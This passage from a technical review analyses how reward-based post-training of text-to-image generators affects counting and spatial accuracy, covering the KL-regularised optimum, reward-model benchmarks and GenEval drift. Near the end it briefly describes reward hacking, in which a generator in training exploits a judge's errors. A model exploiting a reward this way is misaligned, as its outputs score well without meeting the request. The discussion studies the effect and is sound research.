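Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x) = β · log(p_best(x) / p_base(x)) + β · log Z. Putting that into the objective leaves

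J(p) = β · log Z − β · Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / p_best(x))

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is β times the KL divergence between p and p_best, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when p equals p_best.

DPO is derived from the same formula. When the expression for r(x) is substituted for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, Z cancels because both images in a pair share a prompt. Diffusion-DPO approximates the resulting loss with denoising errors.

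To see what this means for accuracy, suppose every correct image gets one score and every wrong image another. Dividing the new probability of a correct image by that of a wrong one gives

new odds of success = old odds × exp((score if correct − score if wrong) / β)

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If correct images score 3β higher, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A base model that succeeds 13% of the time has odds of 0.149, which become 3.0, a success rate of 75%. If correct images are plainer and score 1β lower, the odds shrink by a factor of 2.7.

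| Base model's success rate | If correct images score 3β higher | If correct images score 1β lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 27% |
| 24% | 86% | 10% |
| 13% | 75% | 5% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three rates are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's counting prompts, GenEval's position prompts, and requests for five or six objects.

### Two predictions

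The left-hand results suggest that training needs some successes to build on. The developer could raise the 0.2% by choosing a smaller β. If β were a quarter as large, the same reward gap would be 12 times the new β, and a success rate of 0.01% would rise to 94%. Only a starting rate of exactly zero cannot be raised this way.

In practice, though, a generator has to produce a correct image before training can reward one. A model with a 13% success rate produces at least one correct image in 96% of groups of 24. At a 0.01% success rate, only about one group in 420 contains a correct image. If the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the generator learns nothing from groups without a correct image.

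Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the corresponding formula for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the reward gap between correct and wrong outputs becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. The gap is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. Mroueh proves that the success rate ends up above the base model's if the base model's rate is strictly between 0 and 100%, and that a rate of zero stays at zero. The proof leaves out clipping and assumes the model can represent any distribution.

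Mroueh also trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. Its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate hardly changed in the examples where it started at zero.

The right-hand column shows the second prediction, that a preference reward can make accuracy worse. This happens if wrong images score higher on balance than correct ones, even though training is working as designed. If correct and wrong images score the same, accuracy doesn't change, no matter how much the images improve in other ways.

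Training can still reduce accuracy when correct and wrong images have the same average score. The formula uses the average of exp(r/β) within each class, which gives the highest-scoring images extra weight. Suppose all correct images score 0, while half the wrong ones score 2β and the other half −2β. Both classes average 0, but a success rate of 13% falls to about 4% because training favours the high-scoring wrong images. This could matter for a plain red image, since correct versions look almost identical and wrong ones can vary widely.

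### One prompt at a time

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. What it learns from "four giraffes" can therefore help with "four zebras". Black and colleagues' model, for example, learned to draw a dolphin on a bike from prompts about other animals. Sharing weights can also do harm if a habit rewarded on one prompt is wrong for another. Partial credit also weakens the first prediction, because a generator that never draws nine cups can still earn rewards for getting closer to nine.

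*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tests how well such a formula describes real training. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by Flow-GRPO on GenEval's checks, using 398 prompts outside the training set, so any gain must carry over from other prompts. If training had multiplied the odds of success by one fixed factor, the odds would have risen by a similar factor on every prompt. The average factor was about six, but it varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise cannot explain 69% of the variation. The gains were larger on prompts where the base model was weaker.

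This rules out a single fixed factor, but the formula allows the reward gap to differ between prompts. GRPO also reinforces rare successes more strongly, so larger gains on hard prompts are roughly what one would expect.

### How much ability the base model has

Bhatnagar also measured how often the base model succeeds when it gets many tries. For the 319 prompts that did not ask for a position, a person who looked through three of its images found a correct one 76% of the time, about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. The base model could already follow these prompts, and it produced correct images often enough for a reward to reinforce them.

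For the 79 prompts that specified a position, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. Across all the prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the base model had failed in 128 tries. The base model solved 10 of those 20 when given 1,024 tries. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The base model's true success rate on those ten may still be above zero, because people checked only the images that automatic judges had passed.

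These prompts asked for at most five objects of a kind. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, studied how number words above ten affect the image. At those counts, an exact-match score barely distinguishes a model that roughly follows the number from one that ignores it, because both miss nearly every time. They therefore kept the object and the starting noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether the larger number produced more objects. A model that ignores the number would get the order right in half of the pairs whose counts differ. People counted the objects in 3,088 images without seeing the prompts.

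| Model | Right order, 2 to 8 requested | Right order, 12 to 25 requested | Exact count, 12 to 30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated rough estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

The model figures cover 16 types of object with one starting noise for each, so they are imprecise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's 57%, for example, has a 95% interval of 43% to 69%. Still, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image followed large numbers about as well as a rough estimator would, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev did not. The median number of objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures stayed between 4.5 and 8.5, regardless of the number requested.

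Information about the requested number reaches Stable Diffusion's image network, and the model can draw large groups, but it lacks a link between the word and the quantity. A simple regression on one of the model's text encodings could put large numbers it had not been trained on in the right order 89% of the time. To test the drawing, Yue and Vance arranged copies of an object in a grid, covered the grid with noise, and let the model carry out the last 31 of its 40 steps. People found the requested number in 59% of these pictures, against 4% when only the prompt gave the number.

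With a reward gap of 3β, the formula would raise a success rate of 4% to 46%. But it gives the same result whether the successes come from skill or luck, and most of these look like luck. To raise the rate for "twenty-five" and "twelve" at once, the network has to learn a connection it doesn't yet have.

Yue and Vance tried several ways to create one. Two versions of the model that others had trained with rewards on small counts ordered small numbers better than the base model, at 95% and 92% against 88%. On requests from 12 to 30, they scored 38% and 32%, against the base model's 49%. Yue and Vance also fine-tuned the model on 1,653 of its own pictures with known counts from 12 to 30. By people's counts, it ordered large numbers no better than a copy trained on shuffled labels. Neither test used a reward on large counts, so we don't know whether that would work.

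*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) had reported a similar obstacle a year earlier. Fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on pictures with known counts soon stopped improving accuracy unless the starting noise was arranged to suit the count. The paper concludes that the model takes its spatial information mainly from the noise. Yue and Vance's results qualify this for large groups in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the coarse part of the noise fixes the layout but finer noise can change the number of objects without changing the layout.

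### Can these networks learn to count at all?

A missing link in a finished model might come from its training data or from its design. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, separated the two by training small generators from scratch on scenes they rendered themselves. There were three tasks:

- **Colours:** a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
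- **Positions:** a sphere in one of ten directions from a brown sphere.
- **Counting:** one to ten identical spheres.

Jeong and colleagues gave the generators each request as a simple code instead of a sentence, which ruled out the text encoder as a cause of failure. They used training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 images and two network designs, an older U-Net and a newer transformer. In some sets every count, colour or direction was equally common, and in others some were much rarer. They used separately trained classifiers to judge the results.

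Accuracy on colours and positions exceeded 90% at every training-set size. Counting was almost perfect with 2,000 images because the networks had memorised them. It dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn the rule from, and recovered at 100,000. Whether some counts were under-represented made little difference. Crowding mattered more. With up to ten objects in the scene, accuracy on colours and positions also fell at 10,000 images, though less than accuracy on counting. Restricting the spheres to a loose grid made counting much more accurate at every training-set size.

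With too little data, counting accuracy peaked early in training and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. The largest counts failed first. Jeong and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 captioned images. The loss fell for both positions and counts, but accuracy rose for positions and fell for counts.

The researchers also withheld some combinations, so a network might be trained on red spheres and groups of seven but never on seven red spheres. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the networks did on them. Accuracy fell least for colour pairs. Wrong counts were usually off by one, while wrong positions were scattered over many directions, as if the network had not learned direction separately from colour. This may be a problem for post-training on a narrow set of prompts, which leaves out most combinations of objects,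 numbers and places.

### Is the training objective the obstacle?

Li and colleagues, who built the Violin benchmark of flat colours and shapes, argue that more data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. They reason that standard training objectives push generators towards images with rich texture and complex content, so a generator has to suppress what it has learned to produce a flat colour. They conclude that the architecture or the objective has to change.

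They argue for the first step but do not test it, and it is doubtful as stated. A denoising network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the training images that fit the noisy picture and the caption. If every picture captioned "plain red" were flat, the best prediction would be flat too. The objective trains the network to reproduce the data, so a preference for texture has to come from the data or from how the network extends what it learned to unfamiliar captions. Lin and colleagues also still trained the network to denoise when they fixed Stable Diffusion's black backgrounds.

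The second step has more support, though mostly from examples. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, gave generators prompts that described scenes breaking the laws of nature and stated what the picture should show. Every model scored lower on these than on ordinary scenes. SANA 1.5's score, for instance, fell from 0.82 to 0.35 with one of the two automatic judges. Replacing common nouns with descriptions improved the scores, which suggests that familiar words lead models to produce familiar images. But the study did not vary the training data, so it can't show what causes this tendency.

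Li and colleagues support the conclusion with a test in which fine-tuning on images of flat colour reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. However, they trained only a small set of added weights, and they say they lacked the computing power to include such images in pretraining. Whether data could be enough therefore remains open.

### Is the architecture the obstacle?

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of negation, counting and spatial relations, concludes more broadly that current architectures have a fundamental flaw that small adjustments cannot repair. The survey includes no training experiments of its own, and some of its premises are much stronger than others.

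Attention, the mechanism by which these networks relate words to parts of an image, processes everything in parallel and has no explicit counter, but a network that uses it may still be able to learn to count. The generators in Jeong and colleagues' study used attention and learned to produce up to ten spheres when they had enough examples. That result doesn't show whether a generator could learn to produce thirty cups in a realistic kitchen.

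The survey's point about data is better supported. It reports that about 0.6% of captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection, contain an explicit negation, that fewer than 2% of training samples show more than five objects, and that fewer than 5% have complex spatial arrangements. If these were independent, about six images in a million would combine all three. Jeong and colleagues confirmed that such gaps do harm by withholding combinations from training. The gaps are a reason to add data, but they aren't evidence against the architecture.

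Vatsa and colleagues also argue that requirements interfere with one another. In their hypothetical example, a model meets each of three requirements 70% of the time but meets all three only about 20% of the time, rather than the 34% expected if the requirements were independent. They cite the original T2I-CompBench, which had no counting category, as evidence of the general pattern.

Another premise, from complexity theory, is that deciding whether an arbitrary set of spatial constraints can be satisfied is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This is true but has little bearing on simple instructions, because it concerns the worst cases as the number of constraints grows. "The dog left of the car" contains only one constraint, which a few lines of code can satisfy.

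Finally, the survey claims that larger models improve only slightly on single requirements and that their performance still collapses when several are combined. It bases this on the Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 reports, and results from newer systems have weakened the claim. GPT-Image-2 scored 87% on VVRBench. The score doesn't show whether scale, data, post-training or a different design was responsible, but it would be unlikely if image generators were generally unable to combine simple requirements.

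## Whether reward models notice wrong counts and positions

According to the formula for the best possible outcome of training, a reward raises accuracy only if correct images score higher on balance than wrong ones. Researchers can test this without training a generator. They use a reward model to score images that people have marked as right or wrong, then check how often the scores agree with those labels. The same test works for object detectors and for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, because these can also judge a generator's images.

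### Wrong counts

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called TIA2. It has 550 prompts, each with 50 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people marked each image as good or bad, and the majority vote set its label. The counting set has 150 prompts for one to six objects of the same kind, such as "three deer", and 43% of its images were labeled good.

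The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a correct image higher than a wrong one for the same prompt, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Varied prompts | Two different objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| TextNorm | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

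The two preference models, ImageReward and PickScore, detected wrong counts better than CLIP and BLIP-2, which had no preference training. But the preference models were still less reliable on counts than on the other two sets.

TextNorm is the researchers' own correction. It scores the image against the prompt and also against similar prompts with a different meaning, such as "two deer" and "four deer":

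new score = exp(r(x, c) / τ) / [exp(r(x, c) / τ) + Σ_j exp(r(x, c_j) / τ)]

Here r is the original reward, x the image, c the prompt, c_j the alternatives and τ a constant. For example, with τ = 1, a handsome picture that scores 2.0 for "three deer", 1.9 for "four deer" and 1.0 for "two deer" gets a new score of 0.44 for "three deer". A plainer picture that scores 1.8, 0.6 and 0.5 gets a higher new score, 0.64, because its original score depends more on the number in the prompt. Anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt, such as good lighting, cancels out.

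The figures in the table also partly reflect a second change, combining ImageReward with PickScore. Averaged over all prompts, alternatives written by a language model raised PickScore's AUROC only from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Randomly chosen alternatives lowered it to 0.641.

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) asks judges to choose between two images for one prompt. Its pairs for counts and positions come from the datasets behind PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward. A vision-language model selected pairs in which people had preferred a correct image to an incorrect one, and people then checked the selection. PickScore chose the correct image in 68% of the counting pairs, HPS v2.1 in 57% and ImageReward in 54%. These figures count near-ties as errors, so 50% is not the level of guessing. There are only 55 counting pairs, so PickScore's result is uncertain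 by about 12 percentage points either way.

A larger problem is that people had preferred the correct image in every pair. Appearance alone doesn't seem enough to identify the correct image, since an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt got only 53% of the prompt-matching pairs right, excluding ties. But the test has no pairs in which people preferred the image with the wrong count, and that case matters most for post-training.

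### Wrong positions

*MJ-Bench* has 75 pairs for locations and spatial relations. PickScore chose correctly in 59% of them, ImageReward in 58% and HPS v2.1 in 51%, with near-ties again counted as errors.

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-controlled test. GPT-5 wrote prompts that describe several objects and their relative positions, then changed one or more of those positions, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same generator drew both versions, which reduces differences in style. People checked the 365 pairs of images, and each judge being tested had to pick the image that matched the original prompt.

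| Judge | One relation changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 95.8% |

With 365 pairs, the three older preference models are indistinguishable from guessing, so their scores contain almost no information about whether the objects in these images are in the right places. One reason may be that PickScore and HPS v2.1 use CLIP's text encoder, which reads at most 77 word pieces and may cut off the end of a long prompt. They might do better on short prompts such as "the dog left of the car".

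SpatialScore is Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained further on 80,000 pairs that the researchers made in much the same way as the test. This similarity probably inflates its score. Even so, the rise from 60% to 96% shows that a fairly small model can learn to judge positions when the training pairs differ mainly in position.

### One picture with two captions

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed differences in beauty by giving each reward model a single picture with two captions, one right and one wrong. They then checked which caption produced the higher score. The pictures and captions came from existing tests of visual understanding, including CV-Bench and CountBench for counting, and CV-Bench and WhatsUp for spatial relations such as "A is above B".

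| Judge | Counts, CV-Bench | Counts, CountBench | Relations, CV-Bench | Positions, WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.8% | 82.6% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| ImageReward | 55.6% | 63.4% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | 52.8% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| HPS v2 | 56.2% | 79.9% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 62.7% | 87.2% | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.5% | 85.9% | 89.2% | 97.0% |

The four older judges score near 50% on both spatial tests, even though the captions are short, so prompt length cannot fully explain the results of Tang and colleagues. Counting results are more mixed. The models that barely beat chance on CV-Bench score 63% to 83% on CountBench, so they can detect at least some wrong counts.

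Su and colleagues report that HPSv3, which was trained from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, does worse than that model on three of the four tests. They conclude that training on people's preferences weakens a model's visual understanding. On the pairs from Tang and colleagues, however, HPSv3 does better, scoring 65% to Qwen2.5-VL 7B's 60%.

The difference may lie in what each test compares. Preference training compares scores only within a prompt, so scores under different prompts need not be comparable. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

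| | Picture of three dogs | Picture of two dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt "three dogs" | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt "two dogs" | 7 | 9 |

The reward model ranks the pictures correctly for both prompts, which is all that training a generator requires. But it fails the caption test on the picture of three dogs, because it gives that picture a 7 with the wrong caption and a 5 with the right one. Some of HPSv3's apparent loss could come from such differences in scores between prompts, so the caption test may overstate the damage to HPSv3 as a reward.

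Su and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of visual understanding in a smaller model, Qwen3-2B. Updating fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the weights from before and after preference training did not help. They also tried asking the model whether an image was a good image of the prompt and training its probability of answering "Yes". This preserved most of its visual understanding, but it predicted people's preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately.

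CrossPairs mixes ordinary preference pairs with pairs that share a picture but have different captions, so the reward model can't decide those comparisons by which picture is more attractive. TextNorm uses the same idea after training, while CrossPairs builds it into the reward model. The reward model trained with CrossPairs improved at both visual understanding and preference prediction. Using it to choose the best of several generated images improved GenEval results by an average of 4.0%.

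### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can judge an image without any preference training, but the early ones were unreliable. In *MJ-Bench*, the open model InternVL largely chose whichever image came first. Its accuracy across all the prompt-matching pairs was 76% when the correct image came first and 35% when the order was reversed. Its scores of 79% on counts and 81% on locations, which seemed to put it in the lead, came from trials with the correct image first. GPT-4o's accuracy on the counting pairs depended on the rating scale. It was 68% when the model rated images from 0 to 10, and 51% when it rated them from 0 to 5.

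In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon (2024) found that scoring methods based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform simple CLIP scores, particularly on hard examples of errors that generators make naturally. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) warned that tests of vision-language models had not kept up with the complexity of the scenes.

Results from Tang and colleagues show that newer models are much better at noticing wrong counts and positions. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models are more accurate, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, judge about nine in ten pairs or more correctly. Tang and colleagues consider these two too expensive to use as reward models, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every image the generator makes. Cost is therefore one reason developers may train on a weaker judge than the best available.

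### How GenEval's detector fell behind

GenEval's object detector is the usual alternative to a preference model, and in 2023 it agreed with human judgements on 83% of images. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for eight generators in *GenEval 2*. They collected 23,226 judgements, three for each image, and asked about image quality separately so that people would not confuse it with whether the image matched the prompt. The table gives the share of correct images for six of the generators on GenEval's original prompts.

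| Generator | According to GenEval | According to people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

GenEval's error is large enough to change the ranking. People rank Gemini first, but GenEval ranks it below both Qwen-Image and Bagel. When a language model first rewrote the prompts in more detail, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four strongest generators, so the test leaves little room to measure further improvement.

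Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift". The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and newer generators produce pictures that look less and less like those photographs. In one case Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush, but the detector labelled it a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms and hands while birds tend to be in the sky. The rules also cause errors, and a correct image of a suitcase under a table can fail because the two objects' boxes overlap too much.

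Part of the widening gap would appear even if the detector's error rates were the same for every generator, though. A detector that wrongly rejects 12% of correct images and wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect ones would report 46.0% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 79.0% for Bagel and 82.5% for Qwen-Image, all close to the real detector's figures. This happens because a weak generator makes more incorrect images that can be wrongly accepted, and a strong one makes more correct images that can be wrongly rejected. But fixed error rates don't explain the result for Gemini, which would be 83.0% instead of 75.4%. The real detector must reject a larger share of Gemini's correct images than of Qwen-Image's, which is better evidence of drift than the overall trend.

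These differences compare totals, so wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted images partly cancel out, and the study doesn't report counts, colours and positions separately. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling generators during image generation, looked at individual rejections. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and judged that 190 (84%) met the prompt. The disagreements included counts, positions and colours. The check relied on another model instead of people, and it covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many images GenEval wrongly accepted.

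Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with counts from two to seven and relations that include "in front of" and "behind". Each prompt contains three to ten requirements, which the paper calls atoms. "Three pink pigs" has three: the pigs, the colour and the number. Human judges found that the best generator met every requirement in only 35.8% of its images.

An automatic score called Soft-TIFA puts one question per atom to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and takes the probability it gives to the right answer. The score for the whole image is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

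score = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_N)^(1/N)

On GenEval 2, this score had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which is based on one question about the whole prompt. It also remained more accurate on generators released after the vision-language model it used.

However, the geometric mean penalises a failure on a simple instruction, such as a number, less in a longer prompt, although the picture is equally wrong by the rule that every requirement must be met. If Qwen3-VL scores the pigs and the colour at 0.99 each and the number at 0.2, the overall score is 0.58. In a prompt with ten atoms, nine at 0.99 and a wrong number at 0.2, it is 0.84. This may help explain why Soft-TIFA gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6 on the original prompts when people accept only 31.0% of its images.

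### When taste and the prompt disagree

Two studies of how reward models judge the look of pictures at first seem to conflict. One found that the models give higher scores to attractive pictures, and the other found that they give higher scores to plain ones.

*Position* took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite them to request things like blur, clashing colours or gloomy lighting. A generator drew one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed well with people's, judged which picture better matched the rewritten caption. Each reward model also scored both pictures against that caption. HPSv3 gave the better match the higher score only 38% of the time.

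Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a similar bias on their conference poster for the same paper. They tested models on images of a face edited to show different emotions. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the correct image 19% of the time, while BLIP, which has no preference training, did so 96% of the time.

The second study, by Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argues that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to images with rich detail. The researchers divide the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the text, I(v;t), and everything else, I(v|t). They then approximate the CLIP score as

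CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · (I(v;t) + I(v|t)))

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A simple picture that shares 8 of them and adds 8 others scores 0.63. A richer picture that shares 9 and adds 27 scores 0.47, although it covers more of the prompt. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP compares learned lists of numbers, but it explains why CLIP might score a sparse image higher when the prompt is short.

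To test this, Ba and colleagues used language models to expand prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then used strong generators to draw detailed pictures from the expanded prompts. They compared each picture with the image that had won the original comparison. The table below compares their results with those from *Position*.

| Judge | Chose the better match when the prompt asked for an unattractive image | Chose the detailed picture over the earlier winner |
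|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 53% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 58% |
| PickScore | 85% | 75% |
| HPS v2 (v2.1 in the first test) | 57% | 72% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | – |

The two findings are compatible. In the first test, the prompt rules out the attractive picture, so a model does well if it scores the match with the text and badly if it scores looks. In the second, the prompt doesn't mention the extra detail, and the study treats the richer picture as better. CLIP, which mainly measures the match with the text, does well in the first test and little better than chance in the second. HPSv3 shows the strongest bias towards beauty, but Ba and colleagues' comparison does not include it.

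The paper's figures also support a weaker claim than it makes. All four judges in the second column chose the detailed picture more than half the time, and PickScore did so in three cases out of four. Some detailed images receive lower scores, as the paper's examples show, but these judges don't penalise detail on average. The detailed pictures also rank first by construction rather than by human vote.

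A preference for sparse images could even help with simple instructions, since someone who asks for a plain red image wants nothing else in it. Ba and colleagues' alternative, the ICT score, measures how fully an image contains what the text describes and is designed not to penalise additions. That suits a prompt like "a cosy kitchen", but an exact count rules out extra objects. If the prompt asks for four cups, a picture of five also contains four, so a reward for containing what the text describes could miss the error.

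### From judging images to training on the scores

These tests can show whether the error is already in the training signal. If a reward model does no better than chance on positions, its scores won't consistently reward a generator for putting the dog on the left. If it scores attractive pictures above the ones requested, as HPSv3 often does, training can reinforce that error.

The agreement rate measures how often a judge is wrong but not by how much, so it does not show how much harm the errors will do. Suppose all correct images score 0, while 90% of the wrong ones score −β and the other 10%, which are very attractive, score 3β. The judge picks the correct image in 90% of pairs. But the average of exp(r/β) is 1 for correct images and about 2.34 for wrong ones, so training to the optimum would lower the success rate from 50% to 30%. A less accurate judge could be more useful for training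 if its mistakes were all small.

Training also changes the images that the judge has to assess. The tests use images from existing generators, while a generator in training shifts towards whatever scores well, including kinds of image that no test contained. The detector's trouble with Gemini's images shows that a judge's error rate can depend on which generator made the image. How much a generator exploits such errors, known as reward hacking, depends on the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training and the images it can already produce.

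## Experiments that train on human preference scores

Preference models often miss wrong counts and positions. Training a generator on their scores could therefore make its pictures more attractive but no more accurate, or even less accurate. Several research groups have trained generators this way, but only some tested accuracy before and after.

### PickScore and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward in one of their Flow-GRPO experiments, with and without the KL penalty. In the table below, the PickScores come from the experiment's own test prompts and the other scores from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

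| | Base model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.92 | 6.15 |
| DeQA (freedom from distortion and damage) | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.16 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.24 |

PickScore rose by 1.59 with the penalty. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this means people should choose the new picture 83% of the time. The aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt, also rose, so the pictures probably became more attractive whether or not they matched the text.

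Without the penalty, the generator settled on a single style, and different starting noise led to nearly the same picture. The formula for the best possible outcome of training predicts this, since all the probability moves to the highest-scoring image as β approaches zero. The scores in the table don't measure variety because they rate one image at a time. Trying again no longer helps a user much, because if the first picture has five cups instead of four, the next one probably will too.

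The paper's results table gives no GenEval score for this experiment, but the released model scores 0.54, compared with 0.63 for the base model. With 553 prompts, a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. Training on PickScore did not harm every checkable skill, since the same model's accuracy at rendering text rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The 0.54 is an overall score, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from counts or positions.

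### Accuracy before and after training

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards, including HPS v2 alone, HPS v2 plus CLIP, and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that learned from people's ratings and comparisons of images. They also tried their own method, Pref-GRPO, in which a model related to UnifiedReward compares the images in pairs.

Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using two versions of their own reward model. One version was trained only on people's preferences, while the other was also trained on CrossPairs, in which each picture comes with a right and a wrong caption. CrossPairs made up 24% of the second version's training data, and the wrong captions included counts that were off by one and reversed spatial relations.

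The table shows the percentage of correct images on GenEval.

| Generator and reward | All categories | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | 63 | 50 | 24 |
| PickScore | 54 | – | – |
| **The same generator without guidance** | | | |
| Preferences only, after 10 iterations | about 46 | – | – |
| Preferences only, after 50 iterations | about 39 | – | – |
| Preferences and CrossPairs, after 50 iterations | 61.5 | – | – |
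| **FLUX.1-dev** | 64.6 | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| HPS v2 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 21.0 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 64.9 | 71.8 | 19.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 67.3 | 72.3 | 21.3 |
| Pref-GRPO | 70.7 | 74.1 | 26.0 |

For FLUX.1-dev, the first column is GenEval's usual plain average of the six category scores. Wang and colleagues instead report 62.9 for the base model and 59.3 for HPS v2, apparently because they weighted each category score by its number of prompts for those two models. Their totals for UnifiedReward and for HPS v2 with CLIP are plain averages, so comparing the published totals would overstate the gains.

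Training on HPS v2 is the clearest case of pictures becoming more attractive but less accurate. The aesthetic score rose from 6.13 to 6.20, PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62 and ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, although none of these was the training reward. The share of images with the correct number of objects fell by almost nine points, which is more than the roughly seven points that chance could explain with 320 images per counting score.

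The apparent gain of 2.5 points on position is too small to mean much and is inconsistent with other test results. On T2I-CompBench, training on HPS v2 lowered the score for spatial relations such as left and right from 28.0 to 22.1, and the score for numbers from 61.9 to 56.3. Adding CLIP to the reward returned most scores to roughly their starting values.

UnifiedReward and Pref-GRPO raised accuracy, mainly in other categories. With Pref-GRPO, the share of images with each object in the requested colour rose from 42% to 57%, and the share with both requested objects rose from 80% to 86%. Accuracy on position rose by 7.5 points, probably more than chance would explain, but the model still got about three out of four arrangements wrong. Counting accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, though the number score on T2I-CompBench also rose, from 61.9 to 65.9.

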